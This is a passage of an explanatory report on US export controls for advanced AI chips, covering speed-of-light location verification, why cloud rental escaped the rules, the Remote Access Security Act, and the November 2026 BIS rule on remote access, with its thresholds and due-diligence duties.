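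BIS approved 879,000 chips in six months, about six times the middle estimate of the number smuggled in a year. If China had let them all in, licensed trade would have far exceeded smuggling.

### Checking where a chip is

Smuggling is easier because nobody knows where a chip is after delivery. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed a remedy in 2024 that relies on the speed of light. It works in four steps:

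1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip answered, and measures how long the answer took.
4. The server calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 150 kilometres away for each millisecond of round-trip delay. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which gives roughly 100 kilometres, but the higher figure is safer because a radio link is nearly as fast as light in a vacuum.

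Suppose an exporter declares that a chip is in Johor, just across the border from Singapore, and a server in Singapore gets an answer from it in 2 milliseconds. The chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. It can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because an answer from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem nearer.

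A slow reply reveals little about where a chip is. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip may be anywhere within 4,500 kilometres of the server, whether in Shanghai or in Johor on a congested network. The method also can't distinguish places on either side of a nearby border. With a server in Hong Kong, for example, a delay of one millisecond is consistent with a chip in either Hong Kong or Shenzhen. The method fails altogether if somebody extracts the chip's secret key, because any computer near the server could then answer in its place.

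A chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't respond to the check. A missing response isn't proof of diversion, but it could help BIS decide which of its thousands of possible visits to make first. The check also shows only location, so the result for a chip in Johor would be the same whether a Malaysian bank or a Chinese AI company was using it.

Nvidia has built location-verification software, Reuters reported in December 2025, but customers choose whether to install it, and smugglers will not install it. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require listed chips to have some means of location verification before export, starting within 180 days of passage. It would also require exporters to report signs of diversion to BIS. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has advanced the bill. In mid-November 2026 senators were still considering proposals to have the Commerce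 Department track AI chips, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*.

Compulsory tracking could also reduce Nvidia's lawful sales. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, but the accusation gave Chinese companies another reason to buy from domestic suppliers.

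## Why renting computing power was not an export

A company in Shanghai that cannot import an H100 can rent one in Malaysia and use it over the internet. Until November 2026, American law generally allowed this kind of remote access, even by companies to which BIS would have refused to license exports of the chips. The legal argument for allowing it is older than the controls on AI chips.

### The argument in four steps

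1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, gives the government power over the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items.
2. An item is a good, a piece of software or technology, meaning technical knowledge.
3. A cloud customer receives none of these. The chips stay in the data centre, and the customer gets back its own data after processing.
4. Selling computing capacity is therefore a service and not an export, so the provider needs no licence, whoever the customer is.

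On 13 January 2009, under the legislation that preceded the 2018 act, BIS answered a company's questions about cloud computing in an advisory opinion, which is a written view on a particular set of facts. BIS (2009) wrote that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR" because the provider ships or transmits nothing to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

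BIS issued two more opinions on cloud computing. One, which BIS dates to 11 January 2011, concerned cloud providers' foreign staff. Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), BIS did not require the provider to get licences for foreign IT staff who could see customers' controlled data, because the provider was not the exporter of that data. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) found BIS's reasoning no clearer than it had been in 2009.

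The other opinion, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), dealt with programs that customers run on the provider's server without downloading them. BIS saw no export of software in this, although technology might be exported. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out that the foreign customer uses the program exactly as if it were on their own hard drive. Likewise, a rented chip does the same calculations for a tenant as for an owner.

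The opinions were a weak legal basis for a large industry. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) noted that, of the main American export agencies, only BIS had issued formal guidance on the cloud. Each opinion depended on its facts, and in 2009 BIS warned that different facts might lead to different obligations. The company had described a provider that could not see which programs its customers ran and whose system assigned machines as they became free.

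BIS never said that it lacked the power to regulate remote use. In 2009, some computers could be exported without a licence only if nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. BIS confirmed that this condition still applied when a cloud provider owned the computer. The only exception was for systems that drew on many machines at once, where nobody could tell which one a given user was on. A computer could therefore be subject to conditions on its use even when the service it provided was outside the EAR.

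### Uploading, downloading and reserving

The four-step argument works best for a customer who sends in ordinary data and gets ordinary results. Other customers put more strain on it.

If an American engineering firm uploads its own controlled simulation program to rented servers in Germany, Hogan Lovells explains that the firm has made an export and must comply with the EAR. The server provider has not made an export. Since 2016, an exporter has been able to avoid making an export in this way by encrypting the material end to end to a set standard and not deliberately storing it in a country under an American arms embargo. An export then happens only when somebody abroad gets the means to read the material. This is more useful for backups than for computing, because a server normally has to decrypt a program before running it.

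Cloud providers can also export software or technology without meaning to. The National Law Review warns that some cloud platforms load software into the memory of the customer's computer to make the service faster, which counts as transmitting the software. Manuals and consulting can count as technology if they are not publicly available. An engineer who helps a Chinese customer get a training run working could therefore need a licence for the advice, even though the customer needs none to rent the chips.

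A customer who downloads a trained model receives a file of weights, the numbers set during training. If the data centre is in the United States, sending that file abroad is an export. But in the 2009 opinion BIS said that the provider was not the exporter of a customer's results. It also said that a foreign customer could not be the exporter, because the EAR defined an exporter as a person in the United States. BIS did not explain who, if anyone, would have to apply for a licence.

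The gap mattered less than it might have, because no control list entry for model weights was ever enforced. The AI Diffusion Rule contained one, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of certain models, and would have extended American jurisdiction over covered weights worldwide. Without that extension, it is doubtful whether the EAR applies at all to the weights of a model that a Chinese company trains in Malaysia.

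The hardest case is a customer that reserves a whole data centre for several years. The provider knows exactly which machines the customer is using, so BIS's reason for making an exception in 2009 does not apply. The customer also begins to look like the chips' end user, much as a factory that leases a lathe is the lathe's user, and a change of end user is an in-country transfer. But the customer never holds the chips, and the operator still houses, powers and repairs them. The question remained unsettled until November 2026, when BIS said that its 2023 rule already covered a company using more than half of a data centre's computing power.

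### What the catch-all clauses could reach

In 2009 BIS said that § 744.6, which restricts the activities of US persons, applied to cloud services even though the services themselves were outside the EAR. An American provider needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or work on chemical or biological weapons anywhere. BIS has since added military intelligence to this section, as described above in the discussion of servicing.

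The clauses on weapons and military intelligence could also block shipment of the chips to the data centre, if the supplier knew of the planned use. Treasury sanctions apply to services as well as goods, so an American provider could not rent to a sanctioned bank without permission. The Entity List was less useful because it restricts sending items to a listed company, and under the 2009 reasoning a listed company that rents chips receives no item.

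These rules all concern a particular customer or use, and none made it unlawful to rent computing power to a Chinese company merely because it was Chinese.

### The statement of 13 May 2025

BIS tried to get more out of the catch-all clauses when it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. In a policy statement, BIS (2025) described three situations that might require a licence. All three involve training AI models for companies with headquarters in China, another country under an American arms embargo, or Macau:

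- **Supplying the chips.** A company exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips to a data centre, knowing that the operator will use them for such training.
- **Changing their use.** A data centre that already has the chips turns them over to such training, which BIS treats as an in-country transfer.
- **Helping.** A US person provides support, or performs a contract, service or job, knowing that it will or may assist such training.

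The sentence introducing these descriptions limits the licence requirement to cases where there is knowledge that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, although the descriptions alone seem to cover every Chinese company that trains a model abroad. For the requirement to apply, the supplier or operator must therefore know who the customer is and what the finished model is for. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* interpreted the statement as creating a red flag, so an operator with such a customer had to ask questions but could continue if the answers were satisfactory.

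An American engineer at a Malaysian data centre would need a licence to help with a covered training run, while a Malaysian colleague doing the same work would not. The data centre's owner, whatever its nationality, could still be liable for changing the use of the chips. BIS also warned that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support such uses, even if they had broken no rule. For an operator that needs a steady supply of Nvidia chips, listing was probably the more serious threat.

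The table applies the statement to four invented rentals at a Malaysian data centre.

| Customer and purpose | What the operator knows | Licence needed under the statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen retailer training a shopping assistant | The customer is Chinese and its purpose is commercial | No |
| Beijing laboratory training a general-purpose model | Military intelligence might one day use the model | Not on that alone, but the operator should ask |
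| Military intelligence institute training a model to sort intercepted messages | The user and the use | Yes |
| The same retailer running a finished model | The customer is Chinese and its purpose is commercial | No, and the three situations cover only training |

The clause works badly for the most important case, the laboratory. An exporter of lathes can at least look at what the factory makes. A general-purpose model can write advertisements or analyse satellite reports, and its developer may not know who will use it until long after the rental has ended. An intelligence officer may well use a popular Chinese model eventually, but expecting that is different from knowing that the model is being trained for military intelligence. BIS did not say how it would treat a model that anybody can download.

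The statement did not mention ordinary military use either. As a policy statement, it only explained existing clauses and left the 2009 opinion in place. Commercial training therefore remained lawful, and that is mostly what Chinese technology companies want foreign chips for. Baker McKenzie wrote in early 2026 that BIS had not broadly regulated mere remote access.

### The rental market

According to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026), data centre operators in places such as Southeast Asia and the Middle East could buy advanced chips more easily than Chinese companies could, and then sold those companies access to them. The chips never entered China, and the headquarters control did not apply as long as the operator and its ultimate parent were headquartered outside China.

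The size of the market is uncertain. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites reports that Chinese companies might rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s in 2026. The institute calculates that this would increase China's total access to advanced computing power by about 60 percent, which implies that China would have about 1.1 million H100 equivalents without the rentals. The rented amount is almost five times the middle estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, although the two figures cover different years and the smuggling estimate counts several types of chips.

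The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, in a data centre in Indonesia. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought the servers for about $100 million from Aivres, an American server maker partly owned by the Chinese group Inspur. INF Tech told the newspaper that it did no research with military applications and complied with American export controls. Whether the rental needed a licence depended on whether that was true, because the May 2025 statement applied only to weapons and military intelligence.

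In December 2025 the Financial Times reported a larger deal in Japan. Tencent had secured most of the roughly 15,000 Blackwell chips in a data centre near Osaka through Datasection, a Japanese company new to the business. Tencent maintained that its use of cloud services was lawful. If the report is right, that one site gave Tencent more computing power than the roughly 10,000 H200s that large Chinese internet companies had each reportedly received by November 2026.

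An operator may be a front for its customer, as Megaspeed is alleged to be. The deals in Indonesia and Japan did not need a front, because both operators had owners other than their customers and the rentals were lawful on their face.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Members of Congress concluded that BIS needed new legal authority. The House of Representatives first passed a Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced it in April 2025, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026.

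Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would amend the Export Control Reform Act by adding remote access wherever the statute mentions exports, reexports and in-country transfers, including its provisions on licences and penalties. Under the House text, remote access has four elements:

- A foreign person uses an item under American jurisdiction.
- The use takes place through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service.
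- The person is somewhere other than where the item is.
- The Secretary of Commerce has determined that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

The access must also be purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent. Negligence is easier to prove than knowledge under the EAR, but the bill does not change the standard for criminal convictions. The bill does not itself require a licence for anything. BIS would have to write regulations and keep two congressional committees informed of the risk, the method and the economic effects, but would not need their approval.

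Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a narrower version, S. 3519, in December 2025.

| | House bill, H.R. 2683 | Senate bill, S. 3519 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person's | Governments, companies and people of China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| To what | Any item under American jurisdiction, including EAR99 | Items on the Commerce Control List |
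| Through what | Any network connection | Infrastructure services: rented servers, processors and storage |

The last row matters most for AI. A customer that rents bare servers and installs its own training software is using an infrastructure service, which both bills cover. Some providers also sell a managed platform, where the customer brings data and the provider's system runs the training. IAPS points out that the Senate bill would not cover these platforms, so a company barred from renting servers could use one to get nearly the same result. It recommends covering platform services too, but only for items on the control list.

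The House bill also appears to cover finished software used online. If so, it would let BIS control access to American AI models as well as chips. According to IAPS, the Commerce Secretary has already sent the AI developer Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring a licence to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. Anthropic shut off access to the models, although it is unclear whether the letter covered people who use a model online without receiving its weights. BIS's 2014 opinion suggests that it did not, at least for software.

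### Arguments for and against the bill

Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act argue that the rules for buying and renting chips should be consistent. Representative Bill Huizenga told the House that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Senator Dave McCormick said that BIS had no authority to require a licence from "bad actors" who train models on chips under American jurisdiction (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). That is true of most commercial training, but BIS's May 2025 statement describes cases in which it could require one.

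The debate was a poor test of the bill. Only supporters spoke, so the debate record does not show why 22 members voted against it. Representative Michael Baumgartner told colleagues that remote access was defined as access by persons from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. That is the Senate definition, while the text before the House covered any foreign person. Representative Gabe Amo said that the bill "demands that the administration act", but it gives BIS a power that BIS does not have to use.

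The main objection to the House bill is that it is too broad. As written, it would let BIS regulate a Canadian accountant's use of American spreadsheet software, and IAPS warns against giving the executive sweeping authority over ordinary software services. The safeguard is that the Secretary must make a determination before imposing a control, and Baker McKenzie infers from this that the bill might not affect every cloud service. But the official who wants the control also makes the determination, so it is a weak check on an administration that uses controls as bargaining chips.

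Cloud companies would also face compliance work even when their customers were harmless. Latham & Watkins advise them to screen customers, monitor where users connect from, and plan for losing access while a licence application is pending. This burden is easier to justify for a customer renting thousands of accelerators than for one renting a few processors for an hour. Neither bill sets a minimum quantity, though BIS could set one by regulation.

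### Where the bill stands

The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and the Senate has not passed either version. In mid-November 2026, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) listed three chip bills in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, but not the Remote Access Security Act. If the Senate does not pass the act before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

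Part of its purpose may survive in the AI OVERWATCH Act, one of the three. The White House added provisions to that bill on Chinese access to American chips through overseas data centres. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revised version would bar China for good from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. It would leave less to BIS's discretion than the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS grant licences or choose not to regulate at all.

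According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the authority. It then issued a rule without the act, relying on the existing statute, which lets it control only exports, reexports, in-country transfers and certain activities of US persons. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

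## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access

BIS announced its rule on rented computing power, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments, due by 19 January 2027. In its announcement, BIS (2026) credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with directing and writing the rule. WilmerHale takes this unusual credit as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

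National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule addresses three ways a Chinese company can get computing power it can't import. The company can rent chips in a foreign data centre, have chips diverted through a third country, or design its own chips and order them from a foreign foundry. For foundries, BIS tightened the licence requirement for certain advanced chips whose designers it has neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that Israeli chip designers can't qualify as authorised, so those without earlier approval face immediate disruption.

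### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had declined to enforce since May 2025. That rule had required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with caps for many countries and free access for a small group of allies. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the Diffusion Rule also allowed each recipient outside that group 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. BIS removed all of this, along with the control on model weights and a special authorisation for data centres.

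BIS kept the provision that extends the EAR worldwide to advanced chips made abroad with American technology. Nvidia's chips can go from Taiwan to a Malaysian data centre without passing through the United States, so without this provision BIS would have no clear authority over many of the shipments the new rule covers.

The licence requirement, which had been worldwide, again covers three groups of countries that raise security concerns, plus the United Arab Emirates and five countries new to the list. The older requirement for companies headquartered in China still applies wherever they operate.

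### What § 744.24 covers

The new control on remote access, § 744.24 of the EAR, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP of computing power to D:5 companies. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips concerned. A D:5 company has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, where BIS lists countries under a US arms embargo. The group has some two dozen members, including China, Russia and Iran.

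| Element | What § 744.24 provides |
|---|---|
| Items | Chips in entry 3A090, except high-bandwidth memory; servers in 4A090; related items in other entries; associated software and technology |
| Place | Any data centre outside the United States |
| Amount | More than 12 million aggregate TPP, at one data centre or across linked ones |
| What the exporter must know | Knowledge in the usual EAR sense, or notice from BIS |
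| Licence exceptions | None |
| How BIS reviews applications | Case by case |

The licence requirement depends more on whom a data centre serves than on where it is, so it applies in Frankfurt or Osaka as much as in Johor. The section does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country.

BIS wrote the control to cover customers that rent through somebody else. The licence requirement applies to computing power provided "to or for" a D:5 company. In the preamble, the official explanation published with the rule, BIS applies this to customers from other countries that train AI models for a D:5 company, take part in such training, or provide models to such a company. A Singaporean developer that rents 1,000 H100s in Japan and trains a model for a Shenzhen retailer would therefore be covered. Read literally, the wording on providing models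 could also cover a developer that rents the same chips for its own purposes and has one Chinese customer for the finished model. BIS will probably have to specify how much that customer must receive for the requirement to apply.

An operator also cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among sites. "Linked data centers" are separate sites whose network lets them share work and resources as one system. If an operator rents a Chinese company 500 H100s in Malaysia and 500 in Indonesia, each site provides about 7.9 million TPP, but the two linked together provide about 15.8 million. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider whether to separate the computing power that serves D:5 customers from the rest.

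The rule is less clear on whether to add together the computing power rented by several small customers. Three unrelated Chinese companies that each rent 300 H100s use about 4.7 million TPP apiece and 14.2 million together. The text refers to access for "companies", which suggests adding them together. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm Katten, describes the test in terms of a single company and advises clients to track computing power for each customer group. A cautious operator would use the combined total until BIS clarifies the point.

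### How much computing power the threshold allows

The threshold comes to fairly few chips. National Law Review worked out the equivalents from the chips' published speeds:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units that exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

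The 758 H100s fit into 95 servers, which at roughly 10 kilowatts each would use about one megawatt before cooling. BIS's May 2025 guidance, by contrast, drew exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts. The threshold is also less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let one recipient import each year.

Both of the large rentals reported in late 2025 would be far above the threshold. If the 2,300 Blackwell chips that INF Tech arranged to use in Indonesia have the same rating as a B200, they total about 83 million TPP, seven times the threshold. Tencent reportedly secured most of the capacity of 15,000 chips near Osaka, and half of those chips would total 270 million TPP at that rating.

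What a company could train with chips just below the line takes a short calculation. For 16-bit numbers, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 35 percent of their top speed. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, and the total is:

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations

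Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest of its Llama 3 models in 2024. The same run would take more than four and a half years on the computing power that § 744.24 allows at one data centre without a licence. The largest training runs since then have probably used at least ten times as many operations, so nobody can train a leading model of 2026 within that limit.

A Chinese company could train a smaller model without a licence. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, which drew attention around the world two years earlier, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. H800s calculate as fast as H100s, so 757 H100s could repeat the run in about five months. This estimate, like DeepSeek's figure, excludes the experiments that precede such a run.

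The five months matter because the threshold applies to how much capacity a customer has and sets no limit on how long the customer keeps it. A company that rents 750 H100s for three years stays below the threshold and gets nearly 20 million chip-hours, while one that rents 2,000 for a week exceeds it and gets 336,000.

BIS's May 2025 statement covered only the training of models for weapons and military intelligence. Section 744.24 has neither limit, so it also covers a Shenzhen retailer that runs an already trained shopping assistant on 800 rented H100s.

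### What the chip seller must find out

The exporter's duty depends on knowledge. Most sellers of servers have little idea who rents them, and under an ordinary catch-all clause that would often be the end of the matter. A note to § 744.24 therefore tells exporters what they must collect if they want to show that they did not know. For a server maker that sells to a data centre in Osaka, the process has four steps:

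1. The data centre checks whether anybody in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls its customers, directly or indirectly.
2. The server maker obtains enough information about those checks to be able to give it to BIS.
3. If nothing suggests a prohibited use, it can ship without a licence. It must then tell the data centre in writing that renting more than the threshold to D:5 companies will need BIS's permission.
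4. If the data centre refuses to provide the information, or can't, the server maker has a red flag and BIS presumes that it knows of a prohibited use. It must resolve the doubt, apply for a licence or give up the sale.

This end-use assurance is unusual because the data centre has to vouch for other companies, some of which may rent on behalf of their own customers, whereas the owner of a Japanese machine tool makes promises about its own factory. In the National Law Review's summary, the seller must know its customer's customers.

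Under the note, once a data centre has withheld the information, the seller is presumed to know, whatever the estimated chance of diversion. In the earlier example with invented figures, an order with one red flag had about a 20 percent chance of diversion. That is not a high probability, but the presumption would still apply if the data centre withheld the information. The word "unable" makes the note stricter, because the presumption also covers an honest operator that has kept poor records or is forbidden by local law to disclose its customers' names.

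Data centres now have a commercial reason to question their tenants, because an operator without good records may be unable to buy from any careful supplier. The threat of losing suppliers ought to influence a data centre more than a one-time buyer of a lathe, because AI accelerators go out of date within a few years and an operator will need the next generation to stay in business.

The checks must cover ownership and control as well as the location of headquarters, which defines a D:5 company. BIS says this is meant to stop companies from escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If a Shenzhen investor holds 30 percent of a Singapore cloud company and appoints half its board, the company may not be a D:5 company, because its headquarters are in Singapore and it has no parent, but the data centre would still have to report the investor. Holland & Knight reads the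 note as widening the definition of an ultimate parent to include control. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) goes further and describes companies under such control as restricted themselves. A seller would be safer treating the investor as a red flag.

A foreign-made product with only a small share of controlled American content normally falls outside the EAR, but resellers can't rely on that allowance here if they know that anyone further along the chain will put the chips to a prohibited use.

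### When the customers change

A data centre can take on Chinese customers long after it buys its chips, and BIS treats this change in customers as an in-country transfer. Suppose an operator in Frankfurt buys 3,000 H100s in January for German customers, and in June a Shenzhen company asks to rent 900 of them. No chip would move, but the rental would raise the computing power the operator provides to D:5 companies from zero to 14.2 million TPP, and the operator would need a licence first.

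The duty falls on whoever has the chips, even if it had no part in importing them. American cloud companies are not exempt. The written notice in the third step above is meant to prevent a foreign operator from claiming that it didn't know about American export law. Japan's new certificate at each sale is similarly meant to bind the next owner of a lathe. The seller has to give the notice only once, at the time of the sale, but the National Law Review advises suppliers to consider whether they would notice a later change of use.

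The rule exempts one use of computing, the "commercial recommender system", which only ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content, such as the next video on a social media site. A D:5 company may rent any amount of computing for this use, but the supplier must first report the arrangement to BIS, including the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks made. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify.

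The exception would suit companies such as ByteDance, which depend on recommendations, but only if they keep those systems apart from their other AI work. A cluster must be both designed and used exclusively for recommender systems, so one that ranks videos and also trains a chatbot does not qualify. It is doubtful that a report would let BIS distinguish the two uses. Katten points out that the legal text and the preamble also disagree. According to the preamble, operators that serve recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence, which would leave the exception with little purpose. A company that wants to rely on the exception should ask BIS first.

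The 90 days come from a separate provision for services that were already running. A data centre that provided a "significant" volume of computing power to D:5 companies before 19 November must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". An application still pending at the deadline would apparently not be enough. BIS does not define "significant", but according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), it is reasonable to expect that the term includes anything above 12 million TPP.

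### Licences for five countries

The rule also requires a licence to ship the stronger chips and servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of how the data centre will use them. BIS considers all five countries likely places for diversion. It reviews each application on its merits and takes into account how well the country enforces export controls and works with American officials. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the Commerce Department will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and could respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations.

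Recipients headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, need no licence. The exporter must instead send BIS a report by the first business day of the following month, listing the companies and their parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

This control applies to the second Malaysian company in the earlier example, which has a Singaporean owner and Chinese customers. The company now needs a licence to buy 1,000 H100s, which it could previously buy without one. An American cloud company in Malaysia can still buy them without a licence. But it would need one under § 744.24 if it intended to rent 800 of those chips to a firm in Shenzhen, because the exemption applies only to the control by destination.

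### Is the United Arab Emirates covered?

The Emirates are also subject to a licence requirement, but it predates the November rule and works differently. Holland & Knight's summary of the rule describes the requirement as new, while most law firms name only the five countries.

In November 2023 the United States began to require licences for advanced chips going to the Emirates, which then belonged to Country Group D:4, a group set up to control missile technology. In July 2026 BIS moved the Emirates to A:5, among the closest allies. The move would ordinarily have ended the licence requirement, but BIS kept it. It exempted only the Emirati government's agencies and companies that it had approved by name, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

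The July rule relied on the worldwide requirement left over from the AI Diffusion Rule. When BIS repealed that requirement in November, it had to name the Emirates separately to preserve the arrangement, which is probably why one firm mistook the Emirates requirement for a new one.

| | Five countries | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|
| Licence required since | 19 November 2026 | 17 November 2023, with exemptions since July 2026 |
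| Who is exempt | Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent | Government agencies and approved companies |
| How BIS reviews applications | Case by case | Presumption of approval |

The approved companies include two AI firms based in the Emirates, which must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their status. Approved companies remain subject to the end-use controls in part 744 of the EAR, including § 744.24, so an approved Emirati company should still need a licence to rent out 1,000 H100s to a Chinese customer.

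### Whether BIS needed a new law

The Export Control Reform Act does not list remote access among the things BIS may control, and the Senate has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would add it.

WilmerHale sets out the case against the rule. BIS appears to regulate a service that foreign companies provide to other foreign companies, which its own 2009 opinion had placed outside the EAR. Congress also described the bill as an expansion of BIS's authority, and BIS supported it without success, which makes it hard for the agency to argue that it already had the power.

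On the other side, most of § 744.24 regulates shipments of goods. A chip going to a data centre needs a licence, and the rental is only the use that triggers the requirement. The older catch-all clauses work the same way. A lathe maker needs a licence because of what a factory will produce, although cutting metal is not an export either. The 2009 opinion could therefore still be correct for cloud computing in general. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the rule narrows BIS's old position without entirely overturning it. The Vanguard USA reports that BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls".

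That defence is good for new shipments but weaker for chips already delivered. When the Frankfurt operator takes on a Chinese tenant, BIS has to argue that the chips' use or user has changed. The operator can reply that it is still the user and that its use, renting out chips, is the same as before the tenant arrived. But BIS has taken this position before, in the May 2025 statement, which treated a switch to training models for weapons or military intelligence as an in-country transfer.

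The 90-day provision is the hardest to defend. A service that began in 2025 and continues unchanged involves no new shipment, and WilmerHale notes that BIS identifies no prohibition that the required licence would lift. The threat of "future export restrictions" suggests that BIS saw this difficulty, because it can refuse to license an operator's next order of chips without proving that the present service is unlawful. That threat may be enough to make an operator that needs the chips comply.

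A court might never decide the question. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's rules from the general statute under which companies usually sue federal agencies, so a challenger would probably have to show that BIS had gone outside its powers altogether. Operators also have to weigh a lawsuit against their need for future licences from the same agency. If Congress passes a remote access law, the dispute will matter only for the period before that law.

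### Whether the 2023 rule already covered rentals

The second dispute is over what the headquarters control in § 744.23, in force since November 2023, covered before the new rule. The control applies to chips sent abroad "for an entity" that counts as a D:5 company, which most exporters took to mean a Chinese buyer or its foreign subsidiary. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS maintains that the control "is not, and has never been" limited in this way. BIS says it applies if the D:5 company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or was the exclusive or primary remote user of the data centre, which BIS defines as using more than 50 percent of the centre's computing power. BIS advises companies that have broken this requirement to report themselves.

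The two sections therefore apply different tests, one to the share of a data centre and the other to the amount. The table assumes a single D:5 customer.

| H100s in the data centre | Rented to the D:5 company | Aggregate TPP | § 744.24 (over 12 million) | § 744.23 as BIS reads it (over 50 percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 9.5 million | No | Licence needed |
| 10,000 | 700 | 11.1 million | No | No |
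| 10,000 | 4,000 | 63.3 million | Licence needed | No |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 95.0 million | Licence needed | Licence needed |

Nvidia has reportedly demanded that most of a data centre's business be non-Chinese. Such a promise fits the test in § 744.23, but the operator in the third row could keep it and still provide five times the threshold in § 744.24. A seller that relies on proportions now also needs to ask for absolute figures.

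The wording gives BIS's reading some support. "For" is broader than "to", and if a telecoms company buys 2,300 chips because one Chinese start-up has agreed to use them, it is natural to say that it bought them for the start-up. BIS has a fair argument when the customer is a hidden purchaser or rents an entire data centre.

The argument is much weaker for a tenant with 51 percent. The 2023 regulation contains no such figure, and lawyers at the time understood the headquarters test differently. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explained the matching provision on foreign-made chips as a way to stop companies from buying through "foreign subsidiaries and branches". BIS apparently asked the public in the same rule how it should deal with cloud access. That would be odd if the rule already covered the largest customers, although BIS may have been asking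 only about smaller ones. The May 2025 statement was limited to weapons and military intelligence, and the 2009 opinion remained in place throughout. National Law Review calls the new position retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past data centre deployments contestable.

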